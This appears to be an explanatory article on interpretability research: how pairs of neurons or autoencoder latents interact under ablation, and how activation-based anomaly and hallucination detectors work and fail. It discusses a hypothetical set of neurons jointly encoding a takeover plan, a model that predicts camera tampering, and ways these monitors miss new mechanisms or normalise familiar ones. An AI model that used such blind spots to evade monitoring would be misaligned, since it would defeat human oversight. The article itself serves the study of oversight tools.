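| Log-odds | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.269 | +0.24 |
| Loss | 0.049 | 0.313 | 1.313 | +0.74 |

The units' contributions add up on the first scale, but on the other two the units appear to back each other up. A positive interaction in loss may therefore mean only that the right answer had a large lead before any units were switched off.

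### What to put in a unit's place

Switching a unit off usually means setting its activation to zero. Zero is a normal value for a latent that is inactive on most tokens, but a unit whose activation always stays near 5 never reaches it, so some of the damage from zeroing that unit may come from the unusual value itself. Setting the unit to its average activation instead removes the part specific to the input and keeps the constant part. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use averages in their main tests for this reason.

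The choice of replacement value can change the interaction. Suppose the later neuron outputs the amount by which its reading exceeds 1.5, and zero otherwise. When A and B are both 1, it outputs 0.5. Setting either or both to zero lowers the output by 0.5, so the interaction is −0.5. If each unit averages 0.8, replacing one with its average lowers the output by 0.2 and replacing both lowers it by 0.4, so the interaction is 0 even though the network is the same.

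Researchers can also replace a unit's activation with its value on another, carefully matched input. For "The capital of Ireland is", they might use "The capital of France is". This switches off the Ireland unit, but the capital unit keeps its activation because both prompts mention a capital. Replacing the capital unit's value therefore has a measured effect of 0, and so does its interaction with the Ireland unit, even if the network cannot answer without the capital unit. A prompt about the largest lake in France would change both units.

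Changing how units are switched off does not always change the conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) set activations to zero, then repeated their experiments using averages instead and reached the same conclusions.

### Why nobody tests every pair

The five models that Li and Subramani compared have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each, so each model has 26 to 61 billion pairs. At 1,000 runs a second, testing every pair in the model with the fewest neurons would take about ten months for a single prompt, and the next prompt could give different results.

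A shortlist makes the task manageable. Arora and colleagues kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons before tracing the connections between them. That leaves 499,500 pairs, which would take about eight minutes to test at the same speed. But their scoring method estimates each neuron's effect by replacing the network's nonlinear steps with linear ones, and in a linear network contributions add up. These scores quickly find neurons that matter individually, but they can miss pairs that matter only together. Ablating neurons one at a time has the same weakness, since two neurons that can each do the other's job both score zero.

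Co-activation is another way to choose pairs. If B is inactive throughout a prompt, setting it to zero changes nothing, so A and B usually can't interact there. The exception is when B is a backup unit in a later layer that starts firing only when A is switched off. A and B would then never fire together in normal use, but their interaction would still be positive. Apart from such cases, firing on the same prompt is necessary for an interaction but far from sufficient.

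### Experiments on single units

Most published experiments stop short of measuring interactions. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, asked a simpler question, which was whether neurons that act together also have similar effects when ablated. They trained small networks to classify pictures of digits, Japanese characters or clothing, and recorded 17,280 neurons in each on 9,984 test images. They then drew maps on which neurons with similar activity lie close together, and coloured them by activation, by selectivity for a class, and by how selectively ablation affected that class. The last measure was

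$$\frac{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\text{other}}}{\Delta_{\max} + \Delta_{\text{other}}}$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in accuracy for any class and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the average change for the rest. A unit whose removal costs 3 points of accuracy on trousers and 1 point on the average other class scores 0.5.

The three colourings did not match, so joint activity was a poor guide to the effect of ablation. The comparison is loose because it was made by eye and compares activity on one example image with ablation effects on all images of the class. Meyes and colleagues also ablated one unit at a time for these maps, which they acknowledge can't show whether a unit matters by itself or as part of an important path.

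Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes preliminary experiments on latents that look alike and fire on the same token. The latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but approximates the computation of MLP layers. When a prompt asked for the colour of grass, two latents for "green" were active. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

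The connections to later latents explained the difference. The latent that had no effect connects mainly to latents for hexadecimal colour codes. When the prompt asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this latent changed the answer to the code for blue. The Anthropic researchers weighted each connection by co-activation statistics so that their ranking of connections would reflect effects on ordinary text.

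The next test used ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to pick it out. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right latent first, and random ordering would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when it saw only the texts that activated each latent most. Adding the ranked connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each latent promotes improved it to 0.355.

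The researchers combined co-activation with the network's weights, which makes it more informative than a plain count. A weight shows that one latent could affect another, and co-activation shows whether the two are active together. But each test changed only one latent, so the results don't show the joint effect of two.

A unit can also affect several concepts despite responding to only one. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, then trained autoencoders on two language models' activations for those sentences. Most latents responded to only one of these concepts, yet steering a single latent generally changed several, even when the concepts were uncorrelated in the training sentences. Different latents changed separate parts of the activation space, which suggests that their effects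 mixed in later layers. Responding to a single concept is therefore weak evidence that a latent controls only that concept.

### Experiments on sets

In 2024, Parsons tested whether suppressing related latents together does more damage. The prompts asked GPT-2 Small which sport a famous athlete plays. Parsons took 175 latents that contributed to the answer on all 100 prompts, linked those whose contributions rose and fell together, and found four large clusters. Parsons then suppressed one to four latents, chosen either from one cluster or from different clusters.

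There was no visible difference between the two choices. Parsons had expected suppressing latents from one cluster to do more damage, and suggests that compensation might explain the result. But the experiment didn't subtract the damage from suppressing each latent alone, so it compared sets without measuring interactions. Two sets could do the same total damage even if one contained weak latents with a positive interaction and the other contained strong latents with a negative one.

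The suppression method is another complication. Parsons subtracted a multiple of each latent's direction, which can push the network past zero into the opposite direction. Suppressing more latents did more harm at a middle strength, but less harm when Parsons divided the same total strength among them. The clusters also aren't co-activation clusters in the usual sense, because all 175 latents were active on every prompt. Every pair therefore had a lift of 1 on this task, and only the sizes of the latents' contributions varied.

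Arora and colleagues looked for sets of neurons that are enough to produce a behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, they studied whether a verb agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". If $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, the faithfulness of a set $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the gap with every MLP neuron outside the set at its average, $m(M)$ is the gap in the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the gap with all the neurons at their averages. About 200 neurons were enough for a score close to 1. Ablating just those neurons removed nearly all of the effect.

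That shows the set matters as a whole, but not how the neurons within it interact. Ablating 200 neurons together could have an effect equal to the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately, or a much larger or smaller one. Measuring the difference would take 200 extra runs per sentence and wouldn't show which neurons were responsible for it.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They sorted 23 neurons into six groups, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital", and steered each group. Steering five of the six changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Steering a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. These results suggest a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. If there is such a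 chain, ablating the "Dallas" and "Texas" groups together should weaken the answer "Austin" by less than the sum of the effects of ablating each group alone.

The neurons that matter on one prompt may not be the ones that matter on the next. Li and Subramani studied this with 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each example, they selected the 10 percent of neurons with the highest estimated effects. They defined a task's circuit as the neurons selected for at least half of its examples, and did the same for larger components, namely attention heads and whole MLP layers:

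| Measure | Neurons | Larger components |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 3.9 and 4.5 percent | 88.6 and 78.4 percent |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 29.4 and 26.8 points | 0.7 and 5.4 points |

Each cell gives results for two methods of estimating effects. The neuron circuits are specific to a task but vary from example to example. The larger circuits are consistent across examples but nearly interchangeable between tasks. Sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons. The estimates are also unstable, since the two methods' neuron circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.16.

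Subject-verb agreement may be an unusually favourable case for Arora and colleagues, because their sentences follow a few templates and all involve the same grammatical choice. On more varied tasks, a pair of units can recur only in examples where both units do. A strong interaction on a few prompts could then look negligible when averaged over the whole task. Li and Subramani ablated whole circuits, so their experiments cannot show whether such effects exist.

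### Experiments on pairs

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) do find true interaction effects in *Structure is not mechanism*. They ablated rows of an MLP layer's output weights rather than neurons. Each row combines the activations of all the layer's neurons into one of the numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream.

In DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences, ablating one row raised the loss by 0.022 and ablating another raised it by 0.006. Ablating both raised it by 2.040, an interaction of about +2.01. A shortlist based on single ablations could easily have left out both rows. When the rows were ablated at half strength, the interaction was only +0.05, so the result depends heavily on removing them completely.

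Tzanakakis and colleagues then ablated many combinations of ten such rows and tried to predict the damage that held-out combinations would cause. A model that assigned each row a fixed amount of damage explained 58 percent of the variation. Adding a term for each of the 45 pairs raised this to 79 percent, and the largest of these terms was for the same two rows.

A language model, SmolLM2-1.7B, gave stranger results. Ablating row 227 in one layer raised the loss by 698.9 percent, row 161 by 287.2 percent and row 749 by 2.2 percent. Row 749 had the second-most extreme activation in its layer and row 161 only the fourth, so activation strength was a poor guide to the damage. In pairs, the rises in loss were:

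| Rows | Sum of separate costs | Cost together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1 | 866.6 | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1 | 772.9 | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4 | 2.1 | −287.3 |

The first two interactions could partly reflect the choice of loss as the measure, but the third can't. Removing row 749 slightly raises the loss when row 161 is present and greatly lowers it when row 161 is missing. Because the effect changes direction, no rescaling of the loss can make the two rows' effects additive. It looks as if row 161 is needed only to offset something that row 749 does. But the two rows' weights point in similar directions, which rules out the simplest explanation, that their outputs cancel. Tzanakakis and colleagues got the same numbers from a second, independently written program, but do not propose a mechanism.

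These results strongly demonstrate that components can interact, but each comes from a single model and from rows chosen for their extreme activations. They don't show how often ordinary neurons interact.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, looks for interactions between properties of the text and argues that co-occurrence can't show what a combination computes. "Fire" may often appear with "hearth" and with "forest", but the counts don't show that the first pair suggests comfort and the second danger. Claflin trained an extra model to predict what a sparse autoencoder had missed in OpenLLaMA-3B, using both sums and products of latents. The sums accounted for 95.5 percent of the size of the correction and the products for 4.5 percent.

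Claflin then tested one unit of another autoencoder, which was trained on the extra model's activity. The experiment held the unit at several fixed values and varied whether prompts were formal and whether they were emotional. The unit's effect on the model's word scores depended on the combination of formality and emotion (p = 0.027). This evidence is fairly weak because Claflin had picked the unit from 7,500 for its strong response to these same conditions. The experiment also changed only one unit, so it doesn't measure what happens when two are switched off.

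### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda gave his takeover example, with its pointed-object and sock neurons, in reply to Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. On this view, correct descriptions of the two neurons might leave out what they do together.

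A neuron's output vector is the same whatever else is firing, so the sock neuron can't change what the pointed-object neuron writes. Any new effect must arise later, when another part of the network responds to the two outputs together. Such responses clearly exist, since switching off the rows in DNABERT-2 did little harm separately and a great deal together. Some units also have misleading individual descriptions, such as the apparent second "Tuesday" latent that Clarke and colleagues found. That example comes from reading activations, though, and nobody ablated the latent together with its partners.

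Other evidence supports Cammarata's view. The "say a capital" neuron had a similar effect across many questions, and most of the groups in the Texas example did what their labels suggested. The two "green" latents had different effects despite their similar descriptions, but a better description of each, including what it connects to, explained the difference without referring to combinations. They therefore support Nanda's view less than they first seem to.

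The experiments on pairs used rows with no known meaning, and the experiments on units with clear meanings did not measure interactions, so neither set tests Nanda's objection. Researchers could test it directly by taking pairs of neurons with well-tested descriptions, asking someone to predict from the descriptions what ablating both would do, and then ablating both. If the predictions were usually right, combinations would seldom add anything that the descriptions leave out.

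Cammarata's side could also reply that if a later neuron responds only to pointed objects and socks together, an audit of single neurons could find it. That neuron would then reveal the plan, even if the descriptions of the first two neurons did not. This reply is weaker if the response is spread over thousands of later neurons, or if the combination never occurs in the auditors' text.

Even a successful test on a sample would not give the guarantee that Nanda has in mind. If 3,000 randomly chosen pairs produced no surprises, up to 0.1 percent of all pairs could still be surprising, at the 95 percent confidence level. In a model with 26 billion pairs, that would be up to 26 million pairs.

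## Unusual combinations as a warning sign

Nobody can test 26 billion pairs for surprises, but researchers may only want to know which inputs to examine more closely. An unusual combination then only needs to be evidence that an input, or the way the network handles it, differs from some reference data. This weak claim doesn't establish what the combination means or whether the network has learned anything.

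### Distance from trusted data

The usual method starts with trusted inputs, on which researchers are satisfied with the network's behaviour. They record the activations on these inputs and summarise the joint pattern, most often by each unit's average and the covariance of every pair. They then score each new input by how far its activations lie from that pattern, and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance,

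$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

where $x$ is the list of activations on the new input, $\mu$ is the list of averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The inverse matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where the activations rarely vary.

Suppose that units A and B each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.9:

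| A | B | Distance | Distance if the correlation is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | −2 | 8.9 | 2.8 |

Neither activation is remarkable in either row. The second input stands out only because A and B usually rise and fall together.

The method measures only relationships between pairs of neurons. In the earlier example where C fires exactly when A and B are in the same state, every covariance is zero. A token on which A and B fire without C breaks a rule that held on all the trusted data, but it gets the same distance as every other token.

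Estimating the covariances also takes a lot of data. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so there are about 8.4 million variances and covariances to estimate. With fewer than 4,097 trusted examples, the covariance matrix has no inverse. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) notes that the distance works well when datasets are large enough. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such detectors, lists another weakness, which is that the distance assumes normal data form a roughly elliptical cloud. Autoencoder latents fit that assumption poorly because they are zero on most tokens and occasionally large.

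### From counting neurons to scoring pairs

Software engineers first tried a simpler use of internal activity. When they test an ordinary program, they track how much of its code the tests have run. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed an equivalent for networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a threshold. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7 to 83.6 percent of the neurons in each of three networks.

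High neuron coverage turned out to be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100 percent of neurons, and reports that odd behaviour could still be found afterwards. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure, and found that test suites built to raise it detected fewer defects. Coverage also ignores combinations, because a neuron counts as covered once it has fired, regardless of which other neurons were firing.

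Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, objected that such counts reveal little about any single input. They instead compare an input's activation trace, the full list of its activations, with the traces of the training data. One of their scores estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new one. The other is for classifiers and uses a ratio of distances:

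$$\text{surprise} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest training trace of the same class}}{\text{distance from that trace to the nearest one of another class}}$$

Suppose the network labels a picture "cat". If the nearest cat trace is 3 away, and that trace is 6 away from the nearest trace of any other class, the surprise is 3/6, or 0.5. Comparing whole traces takes account of combinations of values even without a covariance matrix. For example, if the only training traces are (2, 2) and (−2, −2), a new trace of (2, −2) contains no unfamiliar value but is 4 away from both.

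Kim and colleagues tested the scores on images altered to make a network err. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a random altered image scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the best cases, the AUROC reached 1 for digits and 0.945 for small photographs. However, the classifiers had trained on 1,000 altered images of the same type, which a detector for unforeseen faults would not have.

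Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, scored pairs directly and used no abnormal examples. A layer in an image network has many channels, each of which looks for one pattern everywhere in the picture. If $F$ has a row for each channel and a column for each position, the Gram matrix is

$$G = F F^T$$

Each entry multiplies two channels' activations at every position and adds up the products, so it is large when both are strongly active in the same places. Sastry and Oore also computed versions with the activations raised to powers of up to 10, because higher powers give more weight to the strongest activations.

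For each class, the method records the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images. If the network labels a new picture "dog", the method compares the picture's entries with the ranges for dogs. An entry inside its range adds nothing to the score. If the range is 10 to 40 and the new value is 60, the entry adds (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5. In a test on a network trained to classify photographs of animals and vehicles, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of normal pictures, the method rejected 97.6 percent of pictures of house numbers. It did poorly on near outliers, such as photographs in a similar style that show other kinds of object.

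Specific combinations may have mattered less than the design implies. To save time, Sastry and Oore added up each row of the matrix before comparing it with the ranges, and this changed the results by less than 0.5 percent. A row's sum reflects how active one channel is wherever the layer as a whole is active, so the small change suggests it hardly mattered which other channel was involved in an unusual pairing. The early layers were also the most informative. Since researchers often use Gram matrices to capture texture and style, the method may mostly have detected pictures that look different, rather than familiar-looking pictures with odd contents.

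### Detectors on language models

Recent results on language models are uneven. *AP-OOD* (2026) compares ways of detecting unfamiliar text with Pythia-160M, a small model trained on the Pile. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the text, needs no record of internal activity. The table gives the AUROC:

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
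| 4chan | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Reports | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Covid | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Clinical | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Twitter | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

On average, Mahalanobis distance did worse than perplexity. Its score of 0.35 for 4chan is worse than guessing, so 4chan posts usually looked more typical than text from the Pile. The new method, which learns how to pool activations across tokens, did much better. But with the threshold set to classify 95 percent of one group (familiar or unfamiliar text) correctly, it misclassified 56 percent of the other on average.

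Detecting when a model answers a familiar kind of question in an abnormal way is harder than detecting unfamiliar text. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests this with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B fine-tuned to answer correctly when a prompt mentions a character like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions one like "Bob". The detectors were given only easy Alice-type questions as trusted data. They then had to tell the two types apart on hard questions, with names that were not in the trusted data.

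The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It had access to the unlabelled test questions, which helps because a cluster of abnormal inputs is easier to find than a single one. Results varied widely between tasks. On Llama, every average for non-arithmetic tasks was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked on all models and tasks, and Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may suit low-stakes uses.

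The detector did about as well on questions where Alice's and Bob's methods give the same answer (0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama), so it was not simply reacting to wrong answers. It could still have been reacting to the characters, because fine-tuning had taught each model to treat the two groups of names differently. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that the detector had been relying on the names.

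Johnston and colleagues also tried scores that ignore combinations. One applies Mahalanobis distance to autoencoder latents as if they were independent, as in the last column of the table for A and B. Another counts the latents that fire on a new input but never fired on trusted data. That count can be used to detect an unfamiliar latent, but it is zero when an input only combines familiar latents in a new way.

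### The input or the handling

The aim of these experiments is "mechanistic anomaly detection", which comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It means finding inputs that the model processes in a strange way, even if they look innocent, whereas ordinary outlier detection finds inputs that are themselves strange. A very strange input should not raise an alarm if the model processes it in its normal way.

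In one proposed test case, a program turns random bits into a picture by drawing lines and shapes, and a detector has learned to recognise a square in the centre. The detector usually fires because the program drew a square, but occasionally because four separate lines happened to form one. The two pictures may be identical, so only the activity that produced them can distinguish the two cases. The practical worry is a similar ambiguity in a model that predicts a diamond will still appear on a vault's cameras. It normally makes this prediction because the diamond is still there, but it could also do so because it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras.

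To recognise an abnormal reason, researchers need an account of the normal one. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a default guess. If nothing is known about how two quantities are related, estimate

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

and revise the estimate when a reason to do so turns up. Their main example concerns prime numbers. A number up to $N$ is prime with a probability of about $1/\ln N$, so the default predicts about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs of primes that differ by two, or 5,200 pairs below a million. It predicts just as many pairs that differ by one. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3, and noticing this overturns the estimate completely.

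For two units, the default is the expected count used to compute lift. A surplus over that count needs an explanation, and a good explanation should predict the surplus's size. In the earlier code example, the units' shared preference for code accounted for the whole surplus. The no-coincidence principle is the conjecture that there is always an explanation to find. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes it as the claim that every mathematical expression has an adequate explanation of this informal kind. The principle concerns mathematical facts, such as a fixed network's average behaviour over a defined set of inputs, so it does not rule out a chance coincidence in a small sample of text.

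Turning the default into a reliable procedure is difficult. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that Y has a correlation of 0.9 with both X and Z. Nobody has measured the correlation between X and Z. If we presume it is zero, the average of $(X - 2Y + Z)^2$ comes to 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but the average of a square can't be negative. If we instead infer a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 through Y, the average is 0.42. Christiano and colleagues can repair this simple case, but in 2022 they knew of no general method with all the properties they wanted.

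With such a method, researchers could use the network's weights to explain a behaviour on trusted data, then check whether the same explanation accounts for it on a new input. Current detectors instead measure how far the new input's activations are from those on trusted data. A covariance matrix records that two units rise together but not why, so these detectors would miss a new mechanism that preserved the usual correlations. The Alignment Research Center's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its programme.

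### Predicting hallucinations

A more immediate use is to predict hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or that the source text does not support. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) first tested how a model responds when its input stops making sense. They shuffled the words of ordinary texts and counted the active autoencoder latents in Pythia-160M. Shuffling single words raised the count most in a late-middle layer, by an average of 81 latents. Shuffling blocks of 30 words had much less effect.

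They interpret this as the model imposing more concepts on input with less structure. But the autoencoder may cause part of the rise. It was trained on activations from ordinary text and may need more latents to reconstruct other kinds.

Suresh and colleagues then had Gemma 2B summarise 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). Using the latents active on the article before the model wrote a summary, they could predict 27 percent of the variation in the scores. They could also predict whether a score would be above or below the median with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Setting the ten most predictive latents to zero lowered the average score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. This suggests the latents affect hallucination, though if summaries vary from run to run, the worst quarter would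 probably improve somewhat on a second attempt anyway.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every neuron, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output on the words of the answer. A classifier that favours few neurons then selected fewer than one in a thousand. On new trivia questions, half of them answered wrongly, using these neurons to identify wrong answers was 70 to 84 percent accurate across six models, compared with 56 to 68 percent for the same number of random neurons.

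The selected neurons also worked on biomedical questions, and usually on questions about things that do not exist. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where they scored 43 percent on these questions, below both guessing and the random neurons. When Gao and colleagues amplified the selected neurons, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions. The neurons may therefore reflect a general tendency to comply, in which case they would be a useful warning sign but would not show which facts the model lacks.

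*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the method of measuring distance from trusted data. It averages the latent activations of Gemma 2 9B over factual answers and measures each new answer's squared distance from that average. The gap in this distance between hallucinated and factual answers grew about 20-fold between the 24th and 36th of the model's 42 layers. Chen and colleagues do not divide the distance by the normal spread, so part of the growth could come from activations being larger in later layers. They use the distance only to choose layers. The final detector is a classifier on 100 latents that push the output towards wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.93 on questions like those it was trained on and 0.80 on a different set.

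None of the three final detectors has a term for a pair of units:

| Study | Units | What the final score adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | Latents | Each latent's highest activation on the article |
| Gao and colleagues | Neurons | Each selected neuron's contribution to the answer |
| Chen and colleagues | Latents | The activations of 100 selected latents |

A weighted sum can still respond to some combinations, because a high enough threshold can require two on-off units to fire together. But no weighted sum can pick out the cases where exactly one of the two fires, and if activations can vary in strength, one unit at double strength has the same effect as both together. The studies show that activity spread over many units can predict errors, but not that unusual pairs predict them better than the same units considered separately. Adding products of unit activations to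 these classifiers and testing them on new questions would show whether pairs help.

### Most alarms are false

Half the test answers in these studies were wrong, but the faults that matter most are usually rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are faulty, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them while raising false alarms on 1 percent of the rest:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
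| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, about 0.9 percent, are correct. The detector is still useful to someone who can check every alarm, because they would find 90 of the 100 faults by reading about 1 percent of the inputs. But the detector would be a poor basis for blocking inputs automatically. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009 percent, and measuring a rate that low takes hundreds of thousands of trusted inputs.

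This hypothetical detector is also better than the real ones above. The best average AUROC that Johnston and colleagues report is 0.936. If scores for normal and abnormal inputs follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to catching about 43 percent of faults at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Catching 90 percent at that rate would take an AUROC of about 0.995.

Hallucinations are common enough that a larger share of alarms would be right. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, Chen and colleagues' detector would catch about 76 of them, at the accuracy it had on the less familiar questions. It would also flag about 209 correct answers, so roughly one alarm in four would be right.

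Requiring two detectors to agree can help a great deal if their errors are independent. In that case, two detectors like the one in the table would both flag 81 faults and about 100 sound inputs. But Johnston and colleagues found that different detectors tend to do well and badly on the same tasks, so their errors are probably not independent.

Checking many parts of one input makes false alarms more likely. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which looks for failures in robot-control models, computes a Mahalanobis distance for each of several vectors and keeps the largest, so one unlikely vector is enough to trigger an alarm. If an input had 50 such vectors, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 39 percent of normal inputs would trigger one. Researchers therefore have to set the threshold using the largest distance for each whole input.

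Some false alarms come from noise, such as interference between features, but many come from inputs that are unusual but legitimate. An input may concern a new topic, such as software released after researchers collected the trusted data, or it may be in a rare language. A question in Irish about Ireland's capital would activate units for Irish along with units for geography, a combination that may never occur in trusted data that are mostly English.

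A sound but novel inference is the hardest case to judge. A correct proof that borrows a tool from a distant branch of mathematics would activate units that rarely fire together, and so would a confused answer that mixes up the two branches. Both would be far from the trusted data, so measuring that distance would not distinguish the correct proof from the confused answer.

Researchers can reduce such alarms by comparing each input only with trusted inputs in the same language or on the same subject, although this leaves fewer examples for estimating each covariance. They can also add inputs to the trusted data once someone has checked them, but if the checker misses a fault, the detector will treat similar faults as normal. The detector will also miss errors that were already common in the trusted data. For example, if a model always gave Cork as the capital of Ireland, its activations would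 be ordinary when it made that mistake.

Nanda's neurons for pointed objects and socks would have both problems, because knitting patterns mention needles and socks together. If the trusted data included no knitting, the first sock pattern could raise a false alarm, but if it did, the two neurons firing together would look normal even as part of a plan to take over the world. Recording more units might distinguish the two cases, since such a plan would presumably also involve units unrelated to knitting.
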